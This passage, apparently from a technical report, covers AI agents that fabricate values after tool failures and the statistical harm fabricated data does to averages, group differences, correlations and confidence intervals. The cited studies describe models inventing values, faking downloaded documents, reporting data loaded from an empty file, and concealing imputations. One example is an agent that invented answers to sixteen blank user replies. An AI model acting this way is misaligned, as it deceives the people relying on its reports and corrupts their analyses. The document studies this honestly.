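Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied a simpler situation. They used 1,024 questions, each requiring one exact value from a fictional company system, such as an account balance. Only one tool could supply the value, and it always failed, however often the model called it. The tool returned the status "error" in two of the eight kinds of failure, and "ok" without a usable value in the other six.

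They called a response dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or if it declined for a made-up reason such as a non-existent policy. The main analysis covers one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the 688 questions that clearly fell within the tool's stated purpose. The share of dishonest responses was 10.2% with a neutral prompt and 14.1% with a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the tool's value. It was 24.7% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, though that figure comes from a slightly different procedure. Nearly all of the dishonest responses gave a value without a warning.

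The kind of failure mattered much more than the prompt. Under the prompt with the 14.1% rate, none of the 172 responses to an "error" status was dishonest, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. With an "ok" status, the dishonesty rate ranged from 3.5%, when the tool's output broke off before the value, to 45.3%, when the text "[REDACTED]" replaced the value.

Some of that 45.3% may do little harm to a dataset. Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when a model passes on the unusable text as if it were the answer, and their rates combine these cases with invented values. An analyst can still see that the value is missing from a cell that contains "[REDACTED]", so R can be recovered. R is lost when the model invents a balance or records a zero in place of a null.

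The two studies seem to conflict on truncated data, which caused the most fabrication in one and the least of any silent failure in the other. The results differ because of what data remained after truncation. An agent can still add up half of a revenue column, but it can't find a balance in a record that was cut off before that field.

The two studies also differ on explicit errors, after which Kaynar and colleagues still found fabrication in 6 to 15% of runs. Their tasks were longer and offered other sources to try, and they counted any wrong final number as fabricated, even if it came from an ordinary mistake along the way. The rate also depended on the model. When the broken call returned a refusal, DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated, but Llama 3.1 8B did in 33% of runs. Both sets of results fit the idea that agents fabricate most when the tool returns something that could pass for an answer.

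Even capable models don't always disclose a failure after receiving an error message. An older study, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested 11 models on 200 tasks with built-in obstacles. In one group of tasks, the tools for reading the attached file returned only errors. On average, the models still gave a definite answer in 62.5% of these tasks, without mentioning the failure or naming another source. The rate ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. In another group, the agent had to download a document that didn't exist. On average, the models wrote a fake document and passed it off as the download in 45% of cases. GPT-5 often wrote one too, but labelled it as synthetic, so its rate was zero.

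The 62.5% is hard to reconcile with the zero that Sethi and colleagues found after explicit errors. The answer format explains part of the difference. Many of the file-reading tasks required a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which puts the same pressure on a model as a required field. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the models' rates fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. The remaining gap is large and may come from the models or from how easily they could guess the answers. An agent that fills in a database usually has to use a fixed format, so the zero is probably too low for that use.

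Sethi and colleagues also cut the dishonest rate from 14.1% to 0.9% by telling the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed. The line works like an escape value, and a program can store it as a record of R. But the model has to recognise the failure first, and the test didn't include files like the half-read revenue data, where an agent could miss the failure and report success.

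### A search that returns nothing

An empty search result can mean that no such records exist or that the service failed to interpret the query. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested live commercial data services and found that the two cases often look identical. At one service, a search for people with the seniority "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results. The same search with "vice_president" returned none, and the service reported success both times.

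Errors can also add records. When the query gave the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored the size filter and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter. An agent that saved these results would add records of real people, many of whom don't meet the size criterion.

Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary search tasks. One service accepted at least 18 terms in its department field but gave only one as an example, and the models chose an unaccepted term in all 88 attempts. The researchers also let agents continue to a final answer, and 94 of these runs ended with zero rows. In 41% of the 94, the agent told the user that no matching records existed, and in 28% it said so without hedging. In 12% it invented a figure, such as "5 to 7 million engineers". In another 12% it retried with a different term, but none of the retries found any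 records.

Most of the answers hedged, and Li and colleagues say their data don't support the simple story that agents blindly report false negatives. (They are affiliated with Monid, the company whose gateway they used to reach the services.) But the hedges were in prose, and a numeric column may have no room for them, in which case the database gets only a zero. That zero may be harder to catch than an invented figure, because zero is an ordinary count.

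Sometimes the agent causes the empty result. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent that analysed quality data from a simulated factory. When asked about defects at a bonding station, the agent made up an identifier for the station, and the query matched no rows. The agent concluded that the station had no recorded failures and that its quality was excellent. An invented identifier can therefore produce a false zero even when the database works properly. In a follow-up experiment with 72 tool calls, the model invented 43% of the identifiers.

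### A dataset made from column headings

An agent can also invent the data and then analyse it. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven models on 33 research tasks that they couldn't honestly complete. One task asked for maintenance advice based on a file of machine sensor readings. The file contained nine column headings and no data.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named machines that were not in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule. The agent had observed none of the data (R was 0 for the entire dataset), so it was not filling gaps between observed values.

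Given an empty dataset, six of the seven models generated data in all three repeated runs, but GPT-5.2 never did. These results, from the appendix to Yang and colleagues' paper, contradict their statement that every model generates data in this situation. Of the three tasks about missing data, only the sensor task had an empty file. Another supplied a week of electricity readings for an annual forecast, and the third had ocean measurements with many empty cells.

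The appendix also separates making up data from hiding it. The standard prompt told the agent never to stop because of errors, missing data or uncertainty. Yang and colleagues ran the three tasks with and without these instructions, 63 times each:

| | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with made-up data | 36 (57.1%) | 35 (55.6%) |
| Runs that didn't disclose it | 13 (20.6%) | 2 (3.2%) |

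Removing the pressure had almost no effect on how often the agents made up data, but it made them much more likely to admit it, so most of the undisclosed imputations became disclosed ones. This is an improvement, but a limited one for a database. Yang and colleagues note that agents often mention such problems in a limitations section and leave the tables and recommendations unchanged. Anyone who copies only the table into a database therefore loses the disclosure.

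### Values that change after a successful call

A model can also introduce errors when every tool works. Hoang, in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, gave the model in an AI travel agent correct lists of flights and asked it only to present them. The model changed some of the times, abbreviated names and dropped rows. Across the three output formats that the model wrote itself, 11 to 13% of cells counted as wrong. The share of cells the model altered may be lower, because the scoring treats every cell in a table as wrong if the number of rows is off.

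Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the afternoon flights from tables of different lengths. The answer was completely correct in 83% of runs with 5 rows but only 6% with 100 rows. More capable models could handle longer tables. Mistakes carried over into later turns because the model's faulty table became part of its next input. When the model only chose the filter and ordinary software selected and displayed the rows, there were no mistakes in 93 runs.

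A changed departure time is measurement error because the source contained the value. A dropped row is closer to the truncated file, but the model removes the row after the tool has returned all the data. An imputation flag that records only whether the tool call succeeded would miss both errors.

### What is known about ordinary use

None of these experiments shows how many values in real databases are fabricated. The earlier formula p = m × f extends to several kinds of failure. If failure k affects a share mₖ of records, and the agent fabricates in a share fₖ of those cases, then

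p = Σ mₖ fₖ.

Like PhantomFill, these experiments estimate fₖ but not mₖ. Their average rates also depend on the mix of failures the researchers chose. The 14.1% from Sethi and colleagues is an average over eight kinds of failure in equal numbers, and the six silent kinds average 18.8%. If nine in ten failures at a company came with an error message, the same model would fabricate after about 1.9% of failures. If only one in ten did, it would fabricate after 16.9%.

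Even fₖ depends on the surrounding software. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports rates of fabricated tool use from 0% to 42.5% across 13 models, and traces much of the fabrication to replies in which a model wrote both a tool call and a final answer. The software accepted the answer without running the tool, so the answer contained whatever result the model had predicted. Qwen2.5 14B called a tool in 61% of runs with this software and 93.5% with a different interface.

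The closest thing to a field measurement is an analysis of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. A language model read the transcripts and found severe overselling, where the agent gave a seriously misleading account of its work, in about 2% of sessions. In one session, the agent had to interview the user and save the answers for other agents to follow, but the question tool was broken and returned sixteen blank replies. The agent filled in a specific choice for each one without disclosing the imputation, and the user found out only when a summary listed decisions that nobody had made.

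But 2% can't be used as an estimate of p, because it is a share of sessions rather than values and includes other false claims, such as saying that tests had passed. It also leaves out milder cases. A judge that sees only the transcript may be unable to tell that a file should have contained twice as many rows.

Indirect evidence also suggests that silent failures have many opportunities to occur. Li and colleagues checked 2,501 public descriptions of web services and found that 40.1% stated at least one rule in words that software couldn't enforce. This figure doesn't measure how often agents break those rules.

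### Which records get the fabricated values

A tool failure affects particular records, so it determines where fabricated values can appear. The table applies the missingness mechanisms described earlier to some common failures.

| Failure | Records affected | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Brief network fault | Those the agent happened to request at that moment | MCAR, if the order of requests is unrelated to the data |
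| One region's server is down | Every record from that region | MAR given the region |
| File cut off halfway | Those at the end of the file | Depends on how the file is sorted |
| Permission denied | Those that someone chose to protect | Often MNAR |
| Search term the service doesn't accept | One category, such as a job title | MAR given the category |
| Timeout on large responses | Customers with the most transactions | MNAR, if the column counts transactions |

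Suppose a company has five regions of equal size and the northern server is down. If the agent fills every gap, it fabricates 20% of the values in the whole column and 100% of those for the north. The usual remedy for MAR data is to learn from observed records in the same group, but the north has none. Any fill for the north has to come from other regions, older data or what the model learned in training.

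The order of the rows matters when a file is truncated. In the revenue example, the half that arrived contained 32,000 and the missing half only 16,750. An analyst who knew half the rows were missing and assumed MCAR would double the total to 64,000, which is 31% too high. A short file could produce an overestimate by chance, but a file that lists the largest sales first would always produce one. Sorting by revenue makes the missing values MNAR. If the file is in date order, they may be MAR given the date.

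The agent also introduces selection, because it reports some failures and fabricates values for others. Suppose permission errors and truncated files each affected 1,000 records, and that the rates from Kaynar and colleagues apply per record, which is a crude approximation. The permission errors would leave about 781 blanks and 153 fabricated values, while the truncated files would leave 222 blanks and 383 fabricated values. An analyst who studied only the blanks would conclude that most of the missing data came from permission errors, although most of the fabricated values came from truncated files.

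## How far do fabricated values shift an average, a difference or a correlation?

The same fabricated values can leave one statistic intact and badly distort another. The size of the distortion depends on the
fabricated share p, the values the model wrote, and the statistic the analyst calculates from the column. The formulas below assume that the model fills every gap, so p is also the share of records whose true value is missing, and that the dataset is large enough to ignore chance variation.

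### An average

The true average of a column combines the records somebody observed with those nobody did:

true mean = (1 − p) × (mean of the observed values) + p × (mean of the missing true values).

In the stored column, the model's fills take the place of the missing values:

stored mean = (1 − p) × (mean of the observed values) + p × (mean of the fills).

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the bias:

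bias = p × (mean of the fills − mean of the missing true values).

This holds whatever the missingness mechanism is. Suppose a tenth of the call lengths in a database are missing, the missing calls are on average one standard deviation longer than the others, and the model fills each gap with the observed average. The stored average is then biased by 0.1 × (−1), or −0.1 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 8 minutes, the stored average is 48 seconds too short.

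An analyst who dropped the incomplete records would get the same wrong average, so in this case the fills hide the problem but don't make the average any worse. If the calls were missing completely at random, dropping the incomplete records would give the right average, and fills with a different average would introduce an error.

Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, apply the worst-case arithmetic from Manski's poverty example to a survey of young Americans to show how large this bias can get. Employment status for 1991 was missing for 18.4% of the sample, and 78.0% of the rest had a job, so the overall employment rate was between 63.6% and about 82%. Sampling error moves each limit by only about half a percentage point, so the missing answers matter far more than the sample size.

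Any set of fills gives an average between those two limits. The stored average could therefore always be the true one, so checking whether it looks reasonable won't reveal the fills.

Horowitz and Manski also work backwards from an estimate to the assumption it requires. The survey's weights, which are meant to compensate for nonresponse, gave an employment rate of 79.6%. That rate is correct only if about 87% of nonrespondents had jobs. Other researchers had found that people who dropped out of the survey were less likely to work than those who stayed, so the assumption looks doubtful.

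With labels such as "frustrated", a model can estimate the probabilities correctly and still bias the result. If 60% of the untranscribed callers were frustrated, 30% neutral and 10% satisfied, software that always picks the most likely label would record all of them as frustrated. With p = 0.1, the share of frustrated customers would come out 0.1 × (100 − 60) = 4 percentage points too high. Picking each label at random with the right probabilities would remove this bias but would mislabel more individual customers.

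### A difference between two groups

Now suppose the company wants to know whether customers on the old version of its app are more often frustrated than those on the new version. Each group's average has its own bias, so

stored gap = true gap + p₁e₁ − p₂e₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the fabricated shares in the two groups, and e₁ and e₂ are the differences between the mean fill and the mean missing true value in each.

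The two errors cancel if they are equal, but they often won't be, because one group can have more missing values than the other. Suppose 30% of customers are frustrated in both groups, the calls without transcripts are typical of their group, and the model writes "neutral" whenever it has no transcript. If 40% of the old-version calls and 10% of the new-version calls lack transcripts, the database shows 18% frustrated in the old-version group and 27% in the new-version group, a nine-point difference that comes entirely from the transcription rates.

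The formula becomes simpler if values are missing completely at random. Both groups then have the same p, and the missing customers resemble the others in their group:

stored gap = (1 − p) × true gap + p × gap among the fills.

The table applies this to a true gap of 20 percentage points with p = 0.3.

| What the model's fills imply | Gap among the fills | Stored gap |
|---|---|---|
| No difference between the groups | 0 | 14 |
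| Half the true difference | 10 | 17 |
| The true difference | 20 | 20 |
| One and a half times the true difference | 30 | 23 |

The same arithmetic applies to the slope of a regression line when the fabricated values are in the outcome variable, as long as the explanatory variable is complete and both the true and the fabricated values have a straight-line relationship with it.

The first row is likely when the analyst takes the grouping from data the model did not have when it filled in the mood. If the app version is in a separate customer database, for example, the fills can reflect it only through clues in the ticket. The last row could occur if the ticket mentions the version and the model has learned from its training text that people complain about old software. The fills could then also produce a gap where none exists. If the true gap were zero and the gap among the fills were 30,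 the stored gap would be 9.

### The union wage gap

Labour economists encountered the case in the first row of that table in official American data. Hirsch and Schumacher (2004), in *Match bias in wage gap estimates due to earnings imputation*, studied the Current Population Survey (CPS), a US household survey used to compare the wages of union members and other workers. About 30% of the workers in it had imputed earnings. The Census Bureau imputed these earnings using the hot deck, which copies the earnings of a similar respondent, called the donor.

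*Reconsidering Union Wage Effects* (Hirsch, 2003) describes how the Bureau decided which workers were "similar". The Bureau sorted workers into 14,976 cells by schooling, age, occupation, hours, gender, and whether they received tips, commissions or overtime, but it did not match on union membership. Fewer than one in ten private-sector workers belonged to a union, so when a union member didn't report earnings, the Bureau usually filled in the wage of a non-union donor.

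This is match bias, the distortion of a group difference by fills that disregard group membership. Hirsch and Schumacher's formula for it, without control variables, is

understatement = [p₁(1 − d₁) + p₂d₂] × true gap,

where group 1 is union members and group 2 is everyone else, and d₁ and d₂ are the shares of each group's donors who were union members. The bracket adds up the two kinds of mismatch, union members with non-union donors and the reverse. If 30% of each group had imputed earnings and 9% of the donors for each were union members, the bracket would be 0.3 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.3. The estimated gap would lose 30% of its size, just as in the first row of the table.

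The real figures fit this well. For 2001, Hirsch reports a private-sector union wage gap of 0.13 log points with imputed earners included and 0.18 without them, equivalent to wages about 14% and 20% higher than those of comparable non-union workers. Multiplying 0.18 by 0.7 gives 0.126, close to the reported 0.13.

The 0.18 is uncertain. Leaving out the imputed earners assumes that their union gap is the same as everyone else's, but Hirsch and Schumacher found that they had characteristics associated with a larger gap. The estimate also depends on the control variables. Blanchflower and Bryson also corrected for match bias, but they controlled for industry in more detail and left out occupation, and got 0.14 for the same year. Still, the first two estimates differ only in whether they include the imputed earners, so the five-point difference between them is good evidence that the imputed values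 affect the estimate.

Hirsch points out that match bias would exist even if nonresponse to the earnings question were random. The hot deck could also have got the average wage of all workers exactly right despite this bias, in which case checking the imputations against a reliable total would have found nothing wrong.

#### A puzzle that lasted for years

In the CPS files for 1973 to 1978, workers who didn't report earnings had missing values. From 1979, the files included imputed earnings for them. Estimates of the union wage gap dropped sharply at that point, and economists in the 1980s were puzzled by the drop. Hirsch attributes most of it to the inclusion of imputed earnings.

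The imputations also distorted the trend. As more people declined to report their earnings, the understatement grew from 3–4 percentage points before 1994 to about 5 from 1999 on. Standard estimates therefore exaggerated the decline in the union advantage since the mid-1980s.

The Bureau disclosed these imputations, at least in principle, by publishing flags for them, and researchers could have excluded the imputed earners in many of the years concerned. Most studies of the union gap kept them, and Hirsch still described match bias in 2003 as "not well known". The flags marked only about a fifth of the imputed earners from 1989 to 1993, and there were no valid flags for 1994 and most of 1995. Hirsch and Schumacher identified the imputed earners of 1989 to 1993 by checking whether the unedited earnings field was empty.

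So a flag doesn't prevent the bias if analysts have no reason to think it matters. The flag did eventually let somebody find the cause and estimate the size of the error. If a company replaced clerks who left blanks with a model that filled them in, it could see the same kind of break. The gap between its app versions might fall from 20 points to 14 in the month of the change. Without flags or the original tickets, its analysts would probably look for the cause in the app.

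#### Matching on roughly the right thing

Including the relevant variable in the imputation does not always prevent bias. *Match Bias from Earnings Imputation in the Current Population Survey* (Bollinger and Hirsch, 2005) examines variables that the hot deck used only in broad categories. For example, the hot deck matched on schooling without distinguishing every level, so a nonrespondent with a doctorate could get the wage of someone with a lower degree in the same category.

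As a result, wages appear to rise too little with extra schooling within the low, middle and high education groups, and to jump too much between them. Bollinger and Hirsch found the same pattern for age. A language model that fills in mood from only a ticket's priority ("low", "normal" or "high") could distort an analysis of mood by hours spent waiting in the same way.

### Congeniality

Statisticians call an analysis uncongenial when it does not match the way someone else filled in the data. In *Multiple-Imputation Inferences with Uncongenial Sources of Input*, Meng (1994) applies the term to analyses that cannot be derived from the model behind the imputations.

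Xie and Meng restate the formal definition as two conditions. First, the analyst's method, applied to complete data, must give the same estimate and variance as some Bayesian model. Second, that model and the imputer's model must make the same predictions for the missing values, given the observed ones. If both conditions hold, the multiple-imputation rules give the answer that the Bayesian model would have given from the incomplete data.

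The most relevant failure here is an imputation model that omits a variable the analyst studies. *Multiple imputation in data that grow over time* (2019) explains that omitting a variable amounts to assuming it is unrelated to the missing one. The hot deck filled in earnings as if union members earned the same as other workers in their cell. Including variables that the analyst doesn't use is generally safe.

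Congeniality is a relationship between the fills and a particular analysis, so a dataset can't be congenial in itself. In one of Xie and Meng's examples, the imputer assumes a normal distribution. An analyst who estimates the distribution's centre with the sample mean is congenial to that imputer, but one who uses the sample median on the same data is not.

In most of their theory, Xie and Meng assume that the imputer's and the analyst's models are both broad enough to include the truth, and show that the combined inference can still go wrong. The hot deck in the wage case didn't meet that assumption, because it ruled out a union gap that existed. Such cruder failures may be more common than the subtler ones Xie and Meng mostly study. The review *Multiple Imputation* quotes the statistician Jerry Reiter, in whose experience very low coverage comes more often from biased imputed values than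 from the variance formula.

Xie and Meng recommend making an imputation model as rich as is practical, because the imputer can't foresee every later analysis. A language model has an advantage over the hot deck because it can use everything in the document, including free text that would never fit into the hot deck's 14,976 cells. But it can't use what is in other databases. Xie and Meng write that users of public data files have "essentially zero chance" of correcting an overly restrictive imputation model, or even of suspecting a problem.

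### When the fabricated column is the explanation

So far the fabricated column has been the outcome, but an analyst might instead use it as a predictor, for instance to ask whether frustrated customers cancel more often. Fabricated moods that are unrelated to cancellation weaken this relationship. If moods are missing completely at random and the model writes "frustrated" at the right overall rate but independently of cancellation, the difference in cancellation rates again shrinks to (1 − p) of its true size.

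Manski discusses an extreme case from medicine, where p is 1. Researchers wanted to relate patients' outcomes to genetic markers that nobody had measured in those patients. They imputed these from markers that had been measured, using a separate dataset that had no outcomes. Manski concludes that the imputation "accomplishes nothing", because the imputed markers by construction have no relationship with the outcome beyond what the measured markers already explain.

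When the model does use the outcome to fill in missing values, it can cause the opposite error. For example, a company might have 1,000 customers, of whom 20% are frustrated and 20% cancel, with no relationship between the two. The mood is missing for a random 30% of them, and the model fills in "frustrated" if the ticket mentions a cancellation and "neutral" if it doesn't.

| Stored mood | Customers | Cancelled | Cancellation rate |
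|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 200 | 88 | 44% |
| Anything else | 800 | 112 | 14% |

The share of frustrated customers is still exactly 20%, but the database now shows a strong link between frustration and cancellation. This is because the model inferred each customer's mood from whether they had cancelled, and the analyst then used those inferred moods to explain the cancellations.

Errors in a group label are especially damaging when the group is small. Hirsch calculates the effect for union membership, which some survey respondents misreport. If 9% of workers appear to be union members and 2% of all workers are misclassified, in either direction, then only 7.3% are really members and about a fifth of the apparent members are not. This shrinks the estimated union wage gap by 21%, or by 24% after allowing for control variables. The 2% is Hirsch's assumption; the one validation study, from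 1977, pointed to 2.5–3%. These errors came from respondents, but labels invented by a model would have the same effect if they were wrong at the same rate and equally at random.

### A correlation

Fabricated values can push a correlation in either direction. Scale X and Y so that both have a standard deviation of 1, and let r be their true correlation. Let b be the slope of the fills on X, meaning how much the average fill rises when X rises by 1, and let v be the variance of the fills. If values are missing completely at random and the fills have the right average, the stored correlation is

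r* = [(1 − p)r + pb] / √(1 − p + pv).

The numerator is the slope formula from before. The denominator is the standard deviation of the stored column, which falls when the fills vary less than real values do. With r = 0.5 and p = 0.3:

| How the model fills the gaps | b | v | Stored correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always with the average | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| With random real values, ignoring X | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
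| Exactly on the true regression line | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Around the true line, with natural scatter | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

Filling missing values with a constant lowers the correlation because the filled values don't rise with X. The correlation falls further if the constant isn't the column's average. For example, if the average is two standard deviations above zero and an agent records zero after every failed query, the correlation would fall to 0.28.

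Filled-in values that lie on the regression line raise the correlation because they follow X perfectly, unlike real values. A model that always writes the typical value for a given X has the same effect. *Ad-hoc solutions*, a section of van Buuren's textbook, compares this with filling in the average, using daily readings of ozone and sunlight with 24% of the ozone values missing. Filling with the average lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.30, and filling from the regression line raised it to 0.39. The formula gives 0.31 and 0.39.

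The textbook calls filling in values from the regression line "probably the most dangerous of all methods described here", because it seems to preserve the relationships in the data but strengthens them. That warning concerns a line fitted to the dataset itself, and a language model's fills may follow a different line. If X and Y are unrelated but the model's fills follow a line with a slope of 0.5, the formula gives a correlation of 0.17 instead of the true value of zero.

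### When fabricated values do no harm

The bias of a mean can't exceed p times the range of possible values, so a small p keeps it small. If 1% of the moods are fabricated, the overall share of frustrated customers is off by at most one percentage point. But this limit applies only to the column as a whole. The fabricated 1% may all be in one region or one small customer group, where they could be most of the data. The textbook quotes a statistician, Vach, who called it "rather stupid" to believe in a universally safe rate of missing values.

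For larger p, an average stays accurate if the errors in the filled-in values average to zero, even if every filled-in value is wrong. Horowitz and Manski stress that nobody can test this condition with the available data. Testing it would require finding some of the missing values.

Filled-in values can give the correct average and still distort the relationships between variables. A simulation in van Buuren's *Predicting missing values. A good idea?* (2026) compares filling in the best available prediction with filling in that prediction plus random noise. Half of the values of one variable, Y, were missing completely at random, and two other variables explained about a quarter of Y's variance. The results are averages over 200 samples of 1,000 records.

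| Statistic | Truth | Best predictions | Predictions plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of Y | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Standard deviation of Y | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Share of values in the true top tenth | 10.0% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Correlation with X | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Slope with Y as the outcome | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Slope with Y as the explanation | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

The best predictions were harmless for estimating the mean or the slope with Y as the outcome, but they left out almost half of the extreme values and inflated the slope with Y as the predictor by about 70%. The distortion was much smaller when the other variables predicted Y well. When they explained about 85% of the variance in Y, the correlation rose only from 0.87 to 0.90.

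Adding noise corrected every row, although treating the noisy fills as observations still makes confidence intervals too narrow. This was a favourable test because van Buuren's software estimated the predictions and the amount of noise from the observed half of the same data, and the analyses used no variable that the software had left out. Nothing ensures that either condition holds when a language model fills in a form. Its fills could still have the right slope and scatter by chance, but an analyst would need the true values for some of those records to check.

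A filled-in value is harmless when the source supports it. If a form asks for the country and the letter gives an address in Osaka, a model that writes "Japan" adds nothing to the source, so the value isn't fabricated in the sense used here. The textbook makes the same point about near-perfect predictions, where the information was never missing and was "only coded in a different form".

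## Why are the confidence intervals too narrow?

Fabricated values can make an average look more precise than it is, even when they don't change the average itself. Statistical software calculates precision partly from the number of observations, and it counts every filled cell as one.

The usual measure of precision is the standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of chance in which records were collected. For an average, software calculates it as s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the column and n is the number of values in it. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Coverage is the share of intervals built this way that contain the true value, and it should be 95%. If the reported standard error is too small, the interval is too narrow and coverage falls below 95%.

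### A thousand calls, 300 of them fabricated

Suppose a company wants to estimate the average length of its calls, and the lengths have a standard deviation of 480 seconds. Its database has 1,000 records, but a random 300 of the lengths are missing. Only 700 lengths are known, so the standard error should be 480/√700, or 18.1 seconds.

Filling each gap with the average of the 700 observed lengths leaves the estimated mean unchanged but makes its standard error, s/√n, too small for two reasons. The software divides by √1,000 instead of √700, and the 300 identical values shrink the standard deviation from 480 to about 402 seconds. Each multiplies the standard error by √0.7. The reported standard error is therefore 12.7 seconds, 0.70 of the true figure, and the "95%" interval covers the true mean only about 83% of the time.

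Filling each gap with a random draw from the 700 observed lengths restores the natural spread. The software then reports 480/√1,000, or 15.2 seconds, which would be correct if all 1,000 lengths had been observed. The draws also add noise of their own to the average. A formula from Kim (2001), in *Variance Estimation After Imputation*, gives the true variance when no other field helps to predict the missing values:

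true variance = σ² × [1/r + (n − r)/n²],

where σ is the standard deviation of the real values and r is the number observed. The true standard error here is 20.0 seconds, so the reported one is about 0.76 of it, and coverage is about 86%. An analyst who dropped the incomplete records would have had a standard error of 18.1 seconds, so these fills make the estimate less accurate while the software reports it as more accurate.

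These ratios are 1 − p for the average and 1/√(1/(1 − p) + p) for random draws, where p is the fabricated share. They depend only on p, so intervals from a larger dataset with the same p have the same coverage.

| Fabricated share | Coverage, filled with the average | Coverage, filled with random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 94% |
| 10% | 92% | 93% |
| 30% | 83% | 86% |
| 50% | 67% | 78% |

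If only 5% of the values are fabricated, then, this problem alone costs about one percentage point of coverage.

Survey statisticians long made the same mistake with imputations they knew about. Before the 1990s, they customarily treated imputed values as observed, so published variances were too low, according to a case study from the Statistical Society of Canada. The National Institute of Statistical Sciences' *Accounting for Missing Data in Education Surveys* (1999) describes the same habit among analysts of education data and attributes it to the lack of a better alternative.

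### Rubin's rules

Multiple imputation was Rubin's solution to this problem. With m completed datasets, the final estimate is the average of the m separate ones, and Rubin's rules combine two kinds of variance (a variance here is a squared standard error):

- The within-imputation variance, W, is the average of the m variances that the software reports.
- The between-imputation variance, B, measures how much the m estimates differ from each other. It is the sum of their squared distances from their average, divided by m − 1.
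- The total variance is T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B.

W is the uncertainty that would remain if no values were missing, and B is the uncertainty that the missing values add. The 1/m term accounts for the limited number of completed datasets. It adds 20% to B with five datasets and 1% with a hundred.

Suppose the company fills its 300 gaps with random draws from the observed lengths, and repeats this many times. W is 15.2², or about 230, and B is about 69. The total is 299, which gives a standard error of 17.3 seconds. That is much better than 15.2, but it still falls short of the true 18.1. (Averaging over many fills has removed the extra noise that made it 20.0.)

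The intervals are too narrow because every round draws from the same 700 calls. The average of those calls is probably about 18 seconds too high or too low, and every filled-in value has the same error. Since all the estimates share this error, comparing them doesn't reveal it.

Proper imputation accounts for uncertainty in the imputation model's parameters. Rubin defined it by a set of technical conditions, but in practice it means drawing new parameters in each round, as well as new missing values. For the calls, each round would first draw a plausible average length, typically within about 18 seconds of the observed one, and then draw the 300 missing lengths around it. This adds (0.3 × 18.1)², or about 30, to B. The total variance becomes 329, which gives a standard error of 18.1 seconds.

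| How the gaps are filled | Reported standard error | True standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, with the observed average | 12.7 s | 18.1 s | 83% |
| Once, with random draws | 15.2 s | 20.0 s | 86% |
| Many times, with random draws | 17.3 s | 18.1 s | 94% |
| Many times, with proper draws | 18.1 s | 18.1 s | 95% |

With proper draws, B makes up 30% of the total variance, the same as the share of missing values. If other fields had helped predict the missing lengths, B's share would have been smaller.

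Many respectable imputation methods are not proper, including, as Kim notes, the hot deck and regression imputation. Bjørnstad, of Statistics Norway, concludes that Rubin's formula is not valid for the hot-deck methods that statistical offices typically use, and derives alternatives. In the example, ignoring this lowers coverage by only one percentage point, but with half of the values missing, coverage would fall to 91%.

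### Repeated runs of a language model

Someone who realised that a model was filling gaps might run it ten times on each document and apply Rubin's rules to the results. This resembles the third row of the table, because all ten runs use the same weights. The differences between runs show how widely the model's guesses vary, but not whether they centre on the right value. Two of the statistical methods in Holtdirk and colleagues' comparison have the same limitation, and Näf (2026) warns in *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation* that Rubin's rules tend to understate the variance for such methods.

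The limitation could be much more serious for a language model. The hot deck's fills centre on the average of 700 real calls to this company, so we can estimate from the observed data how far off that centre is likely to be. Nothing in the dataset limits how far off a language model's guesses could be. If they are 0.3 standard deviations (144 seconds) too long, the stored average is 43 seconds too high, but Rubin's rules applied to repeated runs would still give a standard error of about 17 seconds.

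In the worst case, every run gives the same wrong answer. Van Buuren asked GPT-4o mini 400 questions about reading passages, ten times each, with and without the passage. One question was what "AFC" stands for in a passage about the Super Bowl. With the passage, the model answered "American Football Conference". Without it, the model gave some version of "Asian Football Confederation" every time. The model was right with the passage but consistently wrong without it on 41 questions, and consistently right either way on another 54. Without the passage, it was therefore wrong on 43% of these 95 questions. In a database, a consistent wrong answer would make the between-imputation variance, B, zero, and Rubin's rules would treat the fabricated value as observed.

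B can also be zero by construction. Rao, in *Variance Estimation in the Presence of Imputation for Missing Data*, notes that multiple imputation doesn't apply to any nonrandom method, because the estimate never changes between rounds. A language model that always picks its most probable next token is close to such a method, so B would stay near zero even after a hundred runs.

### Why more records can make it worse

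A language model's fills don't come from the observed calls, so if the model fills each gap independently, the software's standard error, s/√n, accurately describes how much the stored average would vary from one batch of calls to the next. The resulting interval works well for the average of the stored column. But the company wants the average length of its calls, which differs from the stored column's average by the bias.

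Collecting more records shrinks the standard error but leaves the bias unchanged. Suppose that 5% of the lengths are fabricated and that the fills are off by 0.3 standard deviations on average. The bias is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 standard deviations, or 7.2 seconds. If the fills vary about as much as real lengths do, the results are:

| Records | Standard error | Bias in standard errors | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
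| 1,000 | 15.2 s | 0.5 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 4.8 s | 1.5 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 1.5 s | 4.7 | 0.3% |
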